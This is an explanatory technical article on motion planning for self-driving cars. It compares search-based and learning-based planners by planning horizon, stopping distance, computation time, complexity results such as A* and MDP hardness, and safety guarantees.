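# Search-based and learning-based motion planning for autonomous vehicles: planning horizon, computation time and safety guarantees

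## What must a motion planner do, and how far ahead must it look?

A motion planner is the part of a self-driving car's software that chooses the car's path and speed over the next several seconds. Roboticists formally defined the motion planning problem in the 1970s, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), and related algorithms guide robot arms. But a car needs tens of metres to stop and moves among people whose next moves are uncertain, so its planner has to look well ahead and still finish in about a tenth of a second.

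### From sensor signals to steering commands

Developers usually split automated driving into four tasks: perception, prediction, planning and control (Hagedorn, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023, *Rethinking the Integration of Prediction and Planning*). Perception turns sensor signals into a description of the scene, for example that the lane bends left and a cyclist is 20 m ahead. Prediction estimates where the cyclist and everyone else will be in the coming seconds. Planning chooses the car's own motion, and control converts that motion into steering, throttle and brake commands. Some systems use a single neural network for perception, prediction and planning, which can make it impossible to isolate the part that plans. Either way, planning takes the recent movements of the car and its neighbours, the map and the traffic lights as input, and produces one trajectory.

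Planning also happens at several scales. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) separates route planning (which roads to take), behaviour planning (whether to follow, yield or change lanes) and trajectory planning (the exact motion over the next few seconds). Unlike the route, the trajectory depends on what the cyclist does next, so planning it cannot wait.

A trajectory is a path that specifies when the vehicle should reach each position. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) introduced nuPlan, a benchmark with a simulator and 1,282 hours of recorded driving from four cities. A nuPlan planner outputs a sequence of positions and headings at fixed future times, and a separate controller works out how a car could physically follow them. On a real vehicle, the controller also runs faster than the planner. The learned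 planner in *Safe and Stylized Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving via Diffusion Model* (2026) produced 10 to 11 trajectories a second, while the control cycle of a car's chassis typically lasts 20 ms or less. A 20 ms cycle allows about five control commands per plan.

The car drives only the short first part of each plan before a new plan replaces it. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes this standard scheme, called the receding horizon, in which the planner computes a new trajectory from the latest observations at each step. If the last two seconds of a six-second plan rest on a wrong guess about a pedestrian, the planner has dozens of chances to correct them before the car gets there. But replanning can't help if the car has already used up the distance it needed to brake.

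### States, actions and horizons

NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, a neural network that turns camera images into a trajectory, illustrates most of the basic terms. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed its published code in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*. The network produces a list of 64 *actions*, each consisting of an acceleration and a curvature (how sharply the path bends) that apply for 0.1 s. This 0.1 s is the *time step*, the interval after which the planner may choose a new action within a plan. The *planning horizon*, H, is how far into the future the plan reaches, here 64 time steps or 6.4 s. A *state* describes a vehicle at one instant, normally by its position, heading and speed. A simple formula for vehicle motion turns a starting state and a list of actions into a list of future states.

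Alpamayo 1 chooses accelerations from a continuous range, but many other planners choose from a small set of actions. The *branching factor* is the number of actions available at each time step. A planner that can brake hard, brake gently, hold its speed or accelerate gently has a branching factor of four. It has 16 possible two-step plans, and each further step multiplies the number of plans by four.

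A *policy* is a function from the current situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. It can be learned or written by hand. For example, the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple planner in nuPlan, can be written in a few lines and sets the car's speed based on the gap to the vehicle in front.

nuPlan also uses the Intelligent Driver Model to move the simulated traffic. In that role it is a *model of other road users*, a rule for what everyone else will do while the car carries out its plan. The crudest such model has everybody keep their present speed and heading. The choice matters most where drivers negotiate. When prediction runs first and planning second, as Hagedorn and colleagues point out, the system cannot represent how others will react to the car. A merging car may then wait for a gap that would have opened if it had begun to move over.

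### Searching for a plan, or learning to produce one

A *search-based planner* generates sequences of actions, predicts their results with a model and compares them. The highest-scoring entry in the first nuPlan challenge worked mostly this way. By Karnchanachari and colleagues' account, it shifted the centre line of the lane sideways by various amounts, combined the shifted lines with different speeds, and so obtained a handful of candidate trajectories. It then chose among them with a score that covered collisions, the edges of the drivable area, traffic law and comfort. (A learned component corrected the far end of the plan.)

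A *learning-based planner* makes its choices with a function trained on driving data or simulated driving and needs no comparison step. One nuPlan baseline draws the car, the surrounding road users and the map as layers of an image, passes the image through a standard image-recognition network, and takes the trajectory directly from the network's output. The trajectory then goes to the controller without a collision check.

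A planning method is *sound* if every plan it calls safe is safe in its model, and *complete* if it finds a safe plan whenever the model contains one. A planner that checks a handful of candidates can be sound if its collision check is exact, but it is not complete, because the only safe plan may lie between two candidates. Both properties apply only within the model. If the oncoming lorry stays in its lane in the model but leaves it in reality, a sound planner can still drive into it.

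### How long a car takes to stop

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs v/a seconds and v²/2a metres to stop. Hard braking on a dry road reaches about 7 m/s², while 2 m/s² would feel gentle to passengers.

| Speed | Braking | Time to standstill | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 km/h | 7 m/s² | 2.0 s | 14 m |
| 50 km/h | 2 m/s² | 6.9 s | 48 m |
| 130 km/h | 7 m/s² | 5.2 s | 93 m |
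| 130 km/h | 5 m/s² | 7.2 s | 130 m |
| 130 km/h | 2 m/s² | 18.1 s | 326 m |

The distance grows with the square of the speed, so a car needs nearly seven times as much road at 130 km/h as at 50 km/h. The top speed in the table is the limit that *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets for automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes within its lane for long periods without the driver's input. The regulation defines a collision risk as imminent once braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer avoid the crash. To keep the risk from becoming imminent, a car approaching a stationary queue at 130 km/h has to start braking 130 m away.

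Gentle braking requires a longer planning horizon than emergency braking. The 6.4 s horizon of Alpamayo 1 covers a full emergency stop from 130 km/h but is slightly too short for a gentle stop from 50 km/h.

### A crash just beyond the horizon

Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h on a motorway, its planner has a horizon of 2 s, and a stationary queue begins 140 m ahead. Traffic fills the neighbouring lanes, so the car cannot swerve. A plan to hold speed for 2 s is collision-free at every step and takes the car 72 m, leaving it 68 m short of the queue. The car would then need 93 m to stop, so a crash is unavoidable by the end of the plan.

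Replanning does not prevent the crash. Until the queue is 72 m away, the planner finds in every cycle that the same constant-speed plan is free of collisions, but the last opportunity to stop was at 93 m. In the 0.6 s between these two points, five or six plans in a row pass the collision check although the crash is already certain. The car then brakes at 7 m/s² and hits the queue at about 62 km/h.

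A constant-speed plan covers a distance of vH, and the car needs v²/2a to stop, so the plan reaches the queue in time only if H is at least v/2a plus the latency. Without the latency, this is half the stopping time, about 2.6 s here, and it is enough only if the planner brakes at full strength immediately. For gentle braking, half the stopping time is 3.5 s from 50 km/h and 9 s from 130 km/h. A plan that ends with the car at rest rules out this particular trap, but it must cover the full stopping time given in the table.

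Roboticists call the state at the end of the 2 s plan an inevitable collision state. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024), a paper about aircraft, defines this as a state from which every path the vehicle could follow, however long, eventually passes through a forbidden state. For cars, *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) instead counts a crash as unavoidable when no evasive trajectory exists within a short look-ahead, given the grip of the tyres and assuming that the other vehicles move as recorded.

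The usual mathematical form of the planning problem shows where the gap comes from. Hu and colleagues write trajectory planning as a search for the actions u(k) that minimise a total cost,

J(x(1), u(1)) + … + J(x(H−1), u(H−1)) + J_end(x(H)),

where x(k) is the state at time step k. (They write N for the horizon.) Each state must follow from the one before it under a model of the vehicle, x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), and the states and actions must respect limits and avoid collisions. All of these conditions stop at the horizon. Only the last cost term, J_end, can reflect what comes afterwards, and if it ignores how fast the car is still moving, the plan that ends 68 m from the queue looks excellent. The remedy is a longer horizon, or else some proof about the time beyond it, such as a fallback manoeuvre already checked as safe.

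Plans from a real network show a similar pattern. Guo and Song (2026), in *Hidden Hazards*, ran AutoVLA, which plans 5 s ahead from camera images, on 688 recorded scenes with a road user in or near the car's path. Only 0.6% of the plans collided with such a road user in the first 3 s, but 16.1% did over the full 5 s, with first contact at a median of 4.5 s. Most of the obstacles were stationary cars, and the plan typically kept the car at its current speed until it hit a vehicle that the human driver stopped behind. These percentages are not crash rates, because Guo and Song selected the scenes for their hazards and no car followed the plans, so later replanning could not correct them. Still, checking only the first 3 s would have missed most of the planned collisions.

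When an obstacle appears at very short notice, no planner can prevent every collision by braking. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserted objects into the car's path and calculated whether braking at up to 8 m/s² could still prevent a collision. At a look-ahead time of 0.5 s, braking was insufficient in 22% of the samples in one test set and 28% in another. At the longer look-ahead times, it was always enough.

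### A tenth of a second to plan

Computation time makes a long horizon harder to provide. *Latency* is the time from receiving the inputs to delivering a plan. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) gives 100 ms as the typical limit for real-time driving, which corresponds to a planner running at 10 Hz. In that time a car covers 1.4 m at 50 km/h and 3.6 m at 130 km/h. *Beyond Planning* (2026) uses a tighter limit of 50 ms, for 20 Hz, and perception alone takes about 16 ms of that.

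Alpamayo-R1 took 99 ms on a high-end NVIDIA graphics processor, just within the 100 ms available at 10 Hz. It spent 70 ms generating about 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) of written reasoning and less than 9 ms producing the trajectory. But latency depends on the computer and the software as well as on the planning method. *FlashDrive* (2026) measured 703.8 ms for Alpamayo 1 before its own optimisations and 155.4 ms after them, which is still too slow for 10 Hz. Jeon and colleagues found that preparing the inputs on an NVIDIA desktop machine took about 250 ms before the network started running. At 130 km/h, a car travels 25 m during a 0.7 s delay, more than a quarter of the distance it needs for an emergency stop.

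A planner for fast roads therefore needs a horizon of at least 5 s if its plans are to contain a full stop, and it has roughly 100 ms to compute each plan. It is usually said that no single method can do this and also prove the result safe. Hu and colleagues describe a choice between rule-based systems, which engineers can verify as safe but which fail in situations that nobody programmed, and learned planners, which adapt better but are opaque. Karnchanachari and colleagues write that learning-based planning "lacks formal safety guarantees". On this view, exhaustive search can prove a plan safe within its model because it covers every action sequence or every reachable state of that model, but its computing time can grow exponentially with the horizon H. A learned planner looks as far ahead, or further, with little extra computing time, but it does not prove that its plans are safe.

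## Why does exhaustive search slow down exponentially as the horizon grows?

Each additional time step multiplies the number of possible action sequences by the branching factor b, the number of actions available at each step, so a horizon of H time steps has b^H sequences. A search that treats every sequence separately therefore takes exponentially longer as the horizon grows. But many sequences lead to the same state, and a planner that merges them can reduce the growth to linear. It then has to keep a table of states, whose size grows exponentially with the number of vehicles it describes.

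### Counting action sequences

Suppose a planner chooses one of five actions every 0.5 s: brake, hold speed, accelerate, steer left or steer right. A 4 s plan has eight steps, so there are 5^8 = 390,625 possible plans. An 8 s plan has 16 steps, so there are 5^16, or about 1.5 × 10^11. Each additional second adds two steps, which multiplies the number of possible plans by 25.

At one microsecond per sequence, which is fast for a simulation with collision checks, the 4 s search takes 0.4 s and the 8 s search takes about 42 hours. In the 100 ms available for planning, the car can check every 3.5 s sequence but not every 4 s sequence. A computer a thousand times faster would extend the horizon by only 2 s, to 5.5 s, just long enough for an emergency stop from 130 km/h. A gentle stop from that speed takes 18.1 s, and searching all sequences of that length on the original computer would take about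 two trillion years.

Some ways of reducing the computation still leave it growing exponentially with the horizon. Plans that begin with the same steps can share the simulation of those steps, which turns the list of sequences into a tree with b + b² + … + b^H branches, or about 1.25 × 5^H for b = 5. At 4 s the planner then simulates 488,280 single steps instead of 3.1 million, but each further second still multiplies this number by 25. Dropping a sequence as soon as it collides helps in a narrow street but hardly at all on an open road, where few sequences collide.

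Reducing the number of actions or decisions helps much more. If neighbouring traffic rules out steering, three actions remain, and the 8 s search takes 43 s instead of 42 hours. With 1 s between choices, there are only 390,625 possible 8 s plans, but the car must hold each action for a full second. Iceland, Tuisov and colleagues measured the effect of choosing less often in *Real-Time Motion Planning with Dynamic Hazards* (2026). Their simulated robot had to cross a field of rotating sprinklers without getting wet, while the sprinklers changed speed at random. A selective tree search with 1 s of computing time per decision succeeded in 75.6% of runs when it chose a new action every five time steps, but in only 15.6% when it chose at every step and so could not look as far ahead.

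### Branches for what other drivers do

The counts above assume that the planner can predict exactly how everyone else will move, so each action has only one outcome. If the driver in the next lane may brake or cut in, a good plan includes a response to each case, such as holding speed now, then braking if the other car moves over and accelerating if it doesn't. The search tree then branches twice per time step, once for the planner's action and once for what the planner observes afterwards.

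Cai and Hsu (2021), in *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving*, treat dense city traffic this way. They use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model in which the planner cannot see part of the state. The hidden part here is which route each driver intends to take and whether that driver is paying attention. The planner works with a *belief* β, a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every observation. The value of a belief is

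V(β) = max over a of [ R(β, a) + γ · Σ p(z | β, a) · V(β′) ],

where R is the expected immediate reward of action a, γ is a factor slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards, and the sum runs over all possible observations z. β′ is the updated belief after a and z. To get the value at the top of the tree, the planner needs the value of every β′ one step below, and so on down to the horizon. Building the full tree costs on the order of |A|^H |Z|^H, with |A| the number of actions and |Z| the number of possible observations.

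In the example with five actions, suppose one other driver can do one of three things in each time step. Each step then has 15 branches, so searching 4 s ahead takes 43 minutes instead of 0.4 s, and searching 8 s ahead takes about 208,000 years instead of 42 hours. Adding another driver with three options raises the number of possible observations after each action to nine, and even the 4 s search then takes more than six months. Three observations per driver is a modest assumption, since an observation in the driving model of Cai and Hsu contains the approximate position and velocity of every road user nearby. Planners that run in such traffic sample a small part of the tree or use learned estimates to cut it short, so they don't cover every possibility.

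### Merging sequences that reach the same state

A planner might compare three ways of driving the next 2 s on a straight road: accelerate, brake, brake, accelerate; brake, accelerate, accelerate, brake; or hold the speed throughout. If braking and accelerating are equally strong, all three end at the same position and speed, so the car has the same options afterwards. The planner can keep whichever of the three scores best and drop the others without losing the best overall plan.

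This is *dynamic programming*. The planner stores one entry per state and time step, and for each entry it tries each action once. The cost is about

time steps × states per time step × actions,

which is linear in the horizon. The merging is valid only if the state contains everything that affects the future. If the cost function penalises sudden changes of acceleration, for example, the last acceleration has to be part of the state as well.

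If the planner distinguishes 200 positions along the road, 10 positions across it and 50 speeds, there are 100,000 states per time step. For an 8 s horizon, it computes 16 time steps × 100,000 states × 5 transitions per state = 8 million transitions, which take 8 s at one microsecond each. Each additional second of horizon adds one second of computing time.

At short horizons, filling the whole table takes longer than listing the sequences (4 s against 0.4 s for a 4 s plan). A planner can save time by leaving out positions and speeds that the car cannot reach from its current state. *Speed Optimization Algorithm based on Deterministic Markov Decision Process* (2025) does this for a car merging onto a motorway, and also keeps only some of the reachable positions. Each state in its table belongs to one moment and leads only to states at the next moment, so a single pass backwards from the end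 of the plan gives all the values. Planning the speed took between 3.1 and 23.3 ms.

In *Nonholonomic Motion Planning as Efficient as Piano Mover's*, Nistér, Soundararajan and colleagues (2023) consider merging unavoidable because without it the computation becomes untenable beyond a few time steps. Their planner, developed at NVIDIA for tasks such as parking, searches grids of up to 512 × 512 positions and 512 headings, or 134 million cells. The work is well suited to parallel processing, and running it on a graphics chip made the core of the search 80 to 500 times faster. An 80-fold speed-up would reduce the 8 s in the example to the 100 ms available to a car. However, the parking grid leaves out time and speed, so the result does not apply directly to traffic.

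### Making the sequences meet

With continuous steering and acceleration, two sequences almost never end in exactly the same state. A *state lattice* makes them meet. *MeshSIPP* (Agranovskiy and Yakovlev, 2026) describes how to build one for a wheeled robot. The designer picks a grid of positions and a small set of headings, then computes a library of short motions that the vehicle can follow and that all end on a grid point with one of those headings. Since the shape of a motion doesn't depend on where it starts, one library serves the whole map. The motions become the edges of a graph, which the planner searches for the best route. The library in *MeshSIPP* has 384 motions for 16 headings, an average of 24 per heading.

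A search of the lattice can be sound and complete, but only for plans made of motions in the library. A larger library leaves out fewer safe plans but raises the branching factor. According to Nistér and colleagues, the number of motions per grid point in earlier lattices grows at least in proportion to the resolution, and the longest motions also commit the vehicle for longer.

Lattices for planning in traffic add time as a dimension, and speed where it matters, and have often been coarse to offset the extra states. Ajanovic, Lacevic and colleagues (2018), in *Search-based optimal motion planning for automated driving*, cite a 2009 lattice planner that finished in under 20 ms but offered only seven speed variants and could not plan a full stop. *Spatiotemporal motion planning with combinatorial reasoning for autonomous driving* (2022) judges another well-known road lattice suitable only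 for motorways because of its discretisation.

A planner can also merge states that differ only in time. *Safe interval path planning* groups the obstacle-free moments at each position and heading into unbroken intervals. If a robot can reach a place at several moments within one interval, the planner keeps only the earliest arrival, because the robot can wait there until any of the later ones. Agranovskiy and Yakovlev combined this with a lattice and checked together the motions that sweep the same ground, which made the search two to three times faster over more than 6,000 test problems without worsening the solutions. In simulation, their robot replanned in 50 ms among 20 moving obstacles. But this merging relies on the robot being able to wait in place, which a car at 130 km/h in moving traffic can't do.

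Other methods merge sets of states rather than single states. The model checker UPPAAL, which verifies timed systems, can store a range of possible timings as one symbolic state. Reachability analysis computes a set that encloses every state a vehicle could be in.

### A second vehicle in the table

If the planner takes another car's motion as given, that car adds no states to the table, because the time step determines its position. If the other driver reacts to the planner's car, however, two of the planner's sequences may bring its own car to the same place but leave the other car in different places, depending on whether its driver braked to make room. The planner can't merge those sequences, so each state has to describe both vehicles.

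If each of the two vehicles has 100,000 possible states, there are 10^10 combinations per time step. The computing times below assume that each sequence or transition takes one microsecond to process and that the other driver reacts predictably.

| Horizon | Every sequence separately | Full table, own car only | Full table, two vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 s | 0.4 s | 4 s | 4.6 days |
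| 8 s | 42 hours | 8 s | 9.3 days |
| 12 s | 1,900 years | 12 s | 14 days |

The two-vehicle table still grows linearly with the horizon, but at 8 s it is slower than going through all the sequences. A third vehicle would raise the 9.3 days to about 2,500 years. (A planner that works forward from its current state never visits more states than there are sequences, so merging does not make the count worse. It simply saves little when sequences rarely meet.)

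The same growth appears throughout robotics. Sotirchos and Ajanović (2024), in *Search-based versus Sampling-based Robot Motion Planning*, write that search-based methods are complete and optimal in the discretised space, but that the size of this space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* lists this growth as a main drawback of grid planning, which works well for simple robots moving in a plane but poorly for robots with many joints. In traffic, every road user that reacts adds several dimensions to the space.

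Whether the computation time of exhaustive search grows exponentially with the horizon depends on how the planner models other vehicles. If it treats them as moving obstacles with fixed paths, computation time can grow linearly with the horizon. In dense traffic, where vehicles react to one another, the planner must use either a search tree that grows exponentially with the horizon or a table of states that grows exponentially with the number of vehicles.

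### A*: searching the promising part first

Even a graph of merged states contains many that no sensible plan would visit, such as a standstill in the middle of an empty motorway. A* (pronounced "A star") leaves most of them out and can still prove its answer optimal. It works as follows:

1. Put the current state on a list of open states, with a cost of zero.
2. Take from the list the state with the lowest f = g + h. Here g is the cost of the cheapest known way to reach the state, and h is an estimate of the cost from there to the goal.
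3. Simulate every available action from this state and discard the results that collide.
4. Add the remaining new states to the list. If one of them is already there, keep only the cheaper way of reaching it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the state taken from the list is a goal, then trace the plan back to the start.

The estimate h is the *heuristic*. It is *admissible* if it never exceeds the true remaining cost. For the shortest path across a field, the straight-line distance is admissible, because no path can be shorter.

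Suppose that A* with an admissible heuristic takes a goal state of cost 100 from the list, and that a plan of cost 90 exists. Some state on the better plan must still be on the list, with the cheapest way of reaching it already known. Its g is the cost of the better plan up to that point and its h is no more than the cost of the rest, so its f is at most 90. A* would have taken it first. Hence no better plan exists, although the planner may never have looked at most of the graph. (If the planner never revisits a state it has already expanded, h also must not fall by more than the cost of a step from one state to the next.)

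Ajanovic and colleagues used search to plan the motion of a car on a multi-lane city street with traffic lights. A state in their planner consists of the time, the distance along the road, the lane and the speed. Other vehicles and red lights block regions of this space. From each state, the planner considers every speed, in steps of 1 m/s, that the car could reach with constant acceleration. For each speed, it generates three motions: staying in the lane, changing left and changing right.

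Their cost is mainly the energy used. To obtain the heuristic, the program works backwards from the destination before the trip and computes the least energy needed from each position and speed, taking account of hills and speed limits but ignoring traffic. Apart from the benefit of driving in another vehicle's slipstream, which they treat as negligible, traffic can only block options and raise the cost, so the heuristic is admissible. These values also estimate the cost beyond the planning horizon, which is the role of the term J_end in the usual form of the planning problem.

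Ajanovic and colleagues describe the planner as fast enough for horizons of several hundred metres, but the average computing time they report, 116 ms, is for a horizon of 100 m or 10 s, whichever the car reaches first. At 50 km/h, it reaches 100 m first, after 7.2 s. They tested the planner in simulation on a 750 m stretch of a street in Sarajevo with three traffic lights. In one situation, the car sped up towards a gap, slowed down while changing lanes, then accelerated past another car to catch a green light. A planner that fixed the path before the speed could have missed that plan.

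The quality of the heuristic had a large effect. In randomised versions of the Sarajevo scenario, the search expanded 230 states on average with the precomputed table and 1,089 with a simpler formula for the remaining energy. In a slower, uncompiled version of the program, planning took 1.4 s with the table and 5.7 s with the formula. *CaSCo* (2026) reports a similar gain for a robot reaching into a shelf. The median planning time was 31.3 s with Dijkstra's algorithm, which is A* with h set to zero, and 10.7 s with a heuristic.

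These factors of three to five matter in practice, but if growth is exponential, another second of horizon can cancel them out. *STITCHER* (2025) adds that good admissible heuristics are hard to construct. Earlier planners that searched over libraries of motions often used either a weak heuristic, an inadmissible heuristic that gave up the proof of optimality, or no heuristic, so they scaled poorly to long horizons.

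The sprinkler field shows the benefits and limits of merging and A*. When the sprinklers turned at a constant known speed, Iceland and colleagues ran A* over position, heading and time with seven steering angles. It found a dry path in all 1,000 test cases, with an average length of 114 steps. There are about 10^96 sequences of that length, too many for a search to list. A* took 38.6 s on average, with large variations, which is far too long for a moving car. When the sprinklers changed speed at random, A* no longer applied directly, because it needs a single known future.

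Variable running time is a separate problem in a car. In a comparison by Nistér and colleagues, an A*-family planner took 9 ms in one parking scene and 150 ms in another. Their own exhaustive grid search takes nearly the same time in every scene because it always processes every cell. A heuristic that ignores traffic tends to be least informative when traffic blocks the obvious path, which is also when a late plan could do the most harm.

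A* also gives weaker guarantees for the car in Sarajevo than for a lattice. The planner of Ajanovic and colleagues merges slightly different states if they fall into the same grid cell, so strict optimality is no longer guaranteed. The collision checks assume that other vehicles keep their present speed and lane. A margin around each vehicle absorbs errors in its measured distance, but Ajanovic and colleagues give no guarantee if a vehicle departs from its predicted motion.

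### What the hardness proofs cover

A better algorithm might in principle avoid both kinds of exponential growth. Several results in theoretical computer science count against this, but they prove something narrower than the claim they are often cited for, that planning in traffic is intractable.

*Motion Planning in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (Reif and Sharir, 1994) studies how a body can reach a given position at a given time without hitting obstacles whose paths are known in advance. In three dimensions, with rotating obstacles and a limit on the body's speed, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. No known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time. Without the speed limit, the problem is still NP-hard, which is a weaker result.

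The proof simulates a computer with moving obstacles. Rotating half-discs push a disc through a system of tubes, and the time at which it returns to its starting point encodes the computer's entire memory. A ring-shaped chamber with spinning discs delays the moving disc by exactly the amount that corresponds to the next step of the computation. Deciding whether the disc can return at the required time is therefore as hard as predicting the outcome of the computation. The construction doesn't resemble any real road, and its obstacles may move exponentially fast. Reif and Sharir left open whether the problem stays PSPACE-hard when the obstacles move more slowly.

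They also found easier cases, some of which look more like driving. If the body moves in a plane among a fixed number of convex obstacles that travel at constant velocity without rotating, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. If the body moves along a fixed line while obstacles cross it, the time is of order n log n, where n is the number of obstacle edges. This second case resembles a car that keeps to its lane and chooses only its speed, although the body in the theorem can change speed instantly. With a speed limit, the general problem remains PSPACE-hard even if each obstacle moves along straight segments, as LaValle (2020) notes in a textbook on planning. *Motion planning among time dependent obstacles* (1988) proves that a closely related problem, finding a path through a graph that changes over time, is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is PSPACE-hard and can be solved with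 polynomial memory.

These theorems measure difficulty by the size of the input, such as the number of obstacles and the digits that describe their motion, so they do not show that computing time must grow as b^H. They also concern exact solutions in the worst case, whereas a lattice planner accepts a limited resolution. In *Lower bounds for motion planning*, another part of the textbook, LaValle warns against reading too much into such bounds. If the number of dimensions is capped at 2^1000, more than any robot will ever have, motion planning among fixed obstacles formally becomes solvable in polynomial time, but this result has no practical value.

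Planning in uncertain traffic can be modelled as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. If the planner can see the full state, dynamic programming and other methods find an optimal policy in polynomial time. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that this case is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, so spreading the work over many processors most likely cannot make it very fast. They also showed that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete if the planner sees only part of the state, and NP-complete if it gets no observations at all. Even with unlimited computation in advance, a planner with only partial observations could probably not carry out the optimal policy efficiently as it went along. In the worst case, then, a data centre probably could not solve every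 traffic situation beforehand and give the car a compact set of instructions for driving optimally.

The polynomial result can still allow long computation times for cars, because the time is polynomial in the number of states, and the table's two-vehicle case has 10^10 states per time step. The negative result concerns exactly optimal policies in arbitrary models. A car needs a safe and reasonably good plan in a world with roads and brakes, and the theorem does not establish how hard that is to find.

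*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) describes a planner that replaces the table with a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns a random next state and a reward. From the current state, the planner tries each of the k actions C times, does the same from every resulting state, and continues to depth H. It then averages over the samples and picks the best action at each level, from the bottom of the tree to the top. The running time is of order (kC)^H, and C does not depend on how many states the model has. Adding more vehicles therefore doesn't enlarge the tree, though each call to the simulator may take longer. The policy's expected total reward is guaranteed to be within a chosen error of the best possible.

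The theorem does not give a practical way to plan for a car. With five actions, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, the formulas of Kearns and colleagues give a search depth of 101 steps and trillions of samples for each action at each node of the tree. A small expected loss also doesn't prove safety, because rare collisions may barely change the average.

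Kearns and colleagues also proved that no planner with only a simulator can avoid the exponential dependence on the horizon. They consider a tree with two actions per step and a single reward at one of its 2^H end points, chosen at random. Nothing along the way indicates where the reward is, so the planner has to try on the order of 2^H paths. Of all the results here, this one comes closest to showing that looking further ahead must take exponentially more computation, but driving gives many of the indications that this tree lacks. Braking slightly earlier usually has nearly the same result, and a car closing in on a queue is in a worse position well before it hits anything. A planner that could estimate how good each state is would not have to follow every branch to its end, and Kearns and colleagues suggest using such estimates in place of zeros at the bottom of the tree.

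## Why do learned planners slow down so much less?

While the car is driving, a learned planner produces one action sequence, or a fixed number of them, instead of comparing every possible sequence. The number of sequences therefore doesn't multiply with each time step. A network that builds the plan step by step takes time proportional to the horizon. A network that outputs the whole trajectory at once takes nearly the same time for any horizon, and a policy that outputs only the next action has no explicit horizon. In each case, most of the computation happens during training.

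### One network call per time step

An *autoregressive* model generates a sequence piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. Language models write text this way, and the same technique works for motion. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoregressive network called SMART to predict how other road users would react to a candidate plan. Each piece, or token, represents half a second of one road user's movement. The network picks a token for each road user, updates the scene and repeats.

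One round takes 17.2 ms. The planner uses ten rounds, or 172 ms, to cover 5 s, with 4 s for the plan and 1 s to check how close the car would be to a collision at the end. Each further second covered would add about 34 ms. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, shortening the horizon cuts the prediction time in proportion and slightly worsens the driving. SMART settles on a token in each round and never goes back to try another, so it follows a single sequence, unlike an exhaustive search.

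Other parts of the system produce the car's own plan. They generate five candidates from the map and refine each against its own prediction. Even if all five run in parallel, these other stages bring the total to about 236 ms, more than twice the 100 ms available at 10 Hz, so a planner with linear growth can still be too slow.

The timings in *DELTA* (2026) show the linear growth more directly. The system adds a learned correction to a physics model of a racing car. Predicting 15 steps (0.6 s) ahead takes 2.8 ms, 43 steps take 8.0 ms and 50 steps (2 s) take 9.4 ms, or about 0.19 ms per step in each case. Predicting the results of 16,384 candidate action sequences instead of one raises the time for 50 steps only from 9.4 to 10.3 ms, because a graphics processor handles the candidates in parallel. It can't process the time steps in parallel, because each one starts from the result of the last.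 Exhaustive search is still limited to short horizons, since with five actions per step, 16,384 candidates are just enough to cover every sequence of six steps.

Computation time grows linearly with the planning horizon only if later steps take no longer than earlier ones. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026), a driving model that reprocessed all its past camera frames at every step took 59 ms with 10 frames of history and 169 ms with 100. When the model stored its earlier results, its computation time no longer depended on the length of the history. An autoregressive planner has the same problem because its own predictions add to its history. Another solution is to drop the oldest part of the history. *HorizonDrive* (2026), which generates simulated driving video, keeps a sliding window of past frames, so each new piece takes the same amount of computation even after a minute of video.

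### The whole trajectory in one pass

A one-shot planner outputs all the future positions together. Doubling the horizon doubles the number of positions, but these are a tiny part of what the network computes. *MISTY* (2026) generates 1,024 complete trajectories in 4.4 ms, and the whole planner, including the part that processes the map and the road users, takes 10.1 ms. (That average leaves out unusually slow runs, which are the ones that matter for a deadline.)

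When learned planners take camera images as input, processing the scene takes up most of the computation time. *Vault* (2026) takes 91.4 ms per plan, including 76.3 ms to process sixteen images and 5.4 ms to generate trajectories. In *Latent-WAM* (2026), the corresponding times are 100 ms and 6 ms. Even if doubling the horizon doubled the time needed to generate trajectories, the total would rise by only about 6%.

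These are single measurements at a fixed horizon. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *MPCFormer*, varied the horizon of a planner that is partly learned. A network processes the map and the recent movements of nearby vehicles, then outputs coefficients that describe how the vehicles influence one another. A conventional optimiser uses these coefficients to work out the car's acceleration and steering over the horizon. On a laptop, the two parts took:

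| Planning horizon | Network | Optimiser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 s | 51.1 ms | 24.9 ms |
| 3 s | 57.4 ms | 61.0 ms |
| 5 s | 59.6 ms | 95.0 ms |

When the planning horizon was five times as long, the network's computation time rose by 17%, while the optimiser's almost quadrupled. Hu, Lian and colleagues explain that the network spends most of its time processing past movements and the map, which are the same for every horizon.

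The optimiser is not learned, yet its computation time also grows roughly linearly, by about 17.5 ms per second of horizon. It improves one plan instead of comparing all possible plans, so it may miss a better plan of a different kind, such as passing behind a lorry rather than in front. So a planner can avoid exponential growth without learning if it doesn't compare every possible plan. Learning adds a good first guess about which plan to produce.

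Many learned planners generate the whole trajectory at once but need several passes of the network to do it. *Diffusion* and *flow-matching* planners start with a trajectory of random numbers and make it more plausible with each pass, so their running time depends on the number of passes. *VITAL* (2026) reports 149 ms with one pass and 490 ms with ten, about 38 ms per extra pass, with no corresponding improvement in the predicted trajectories.

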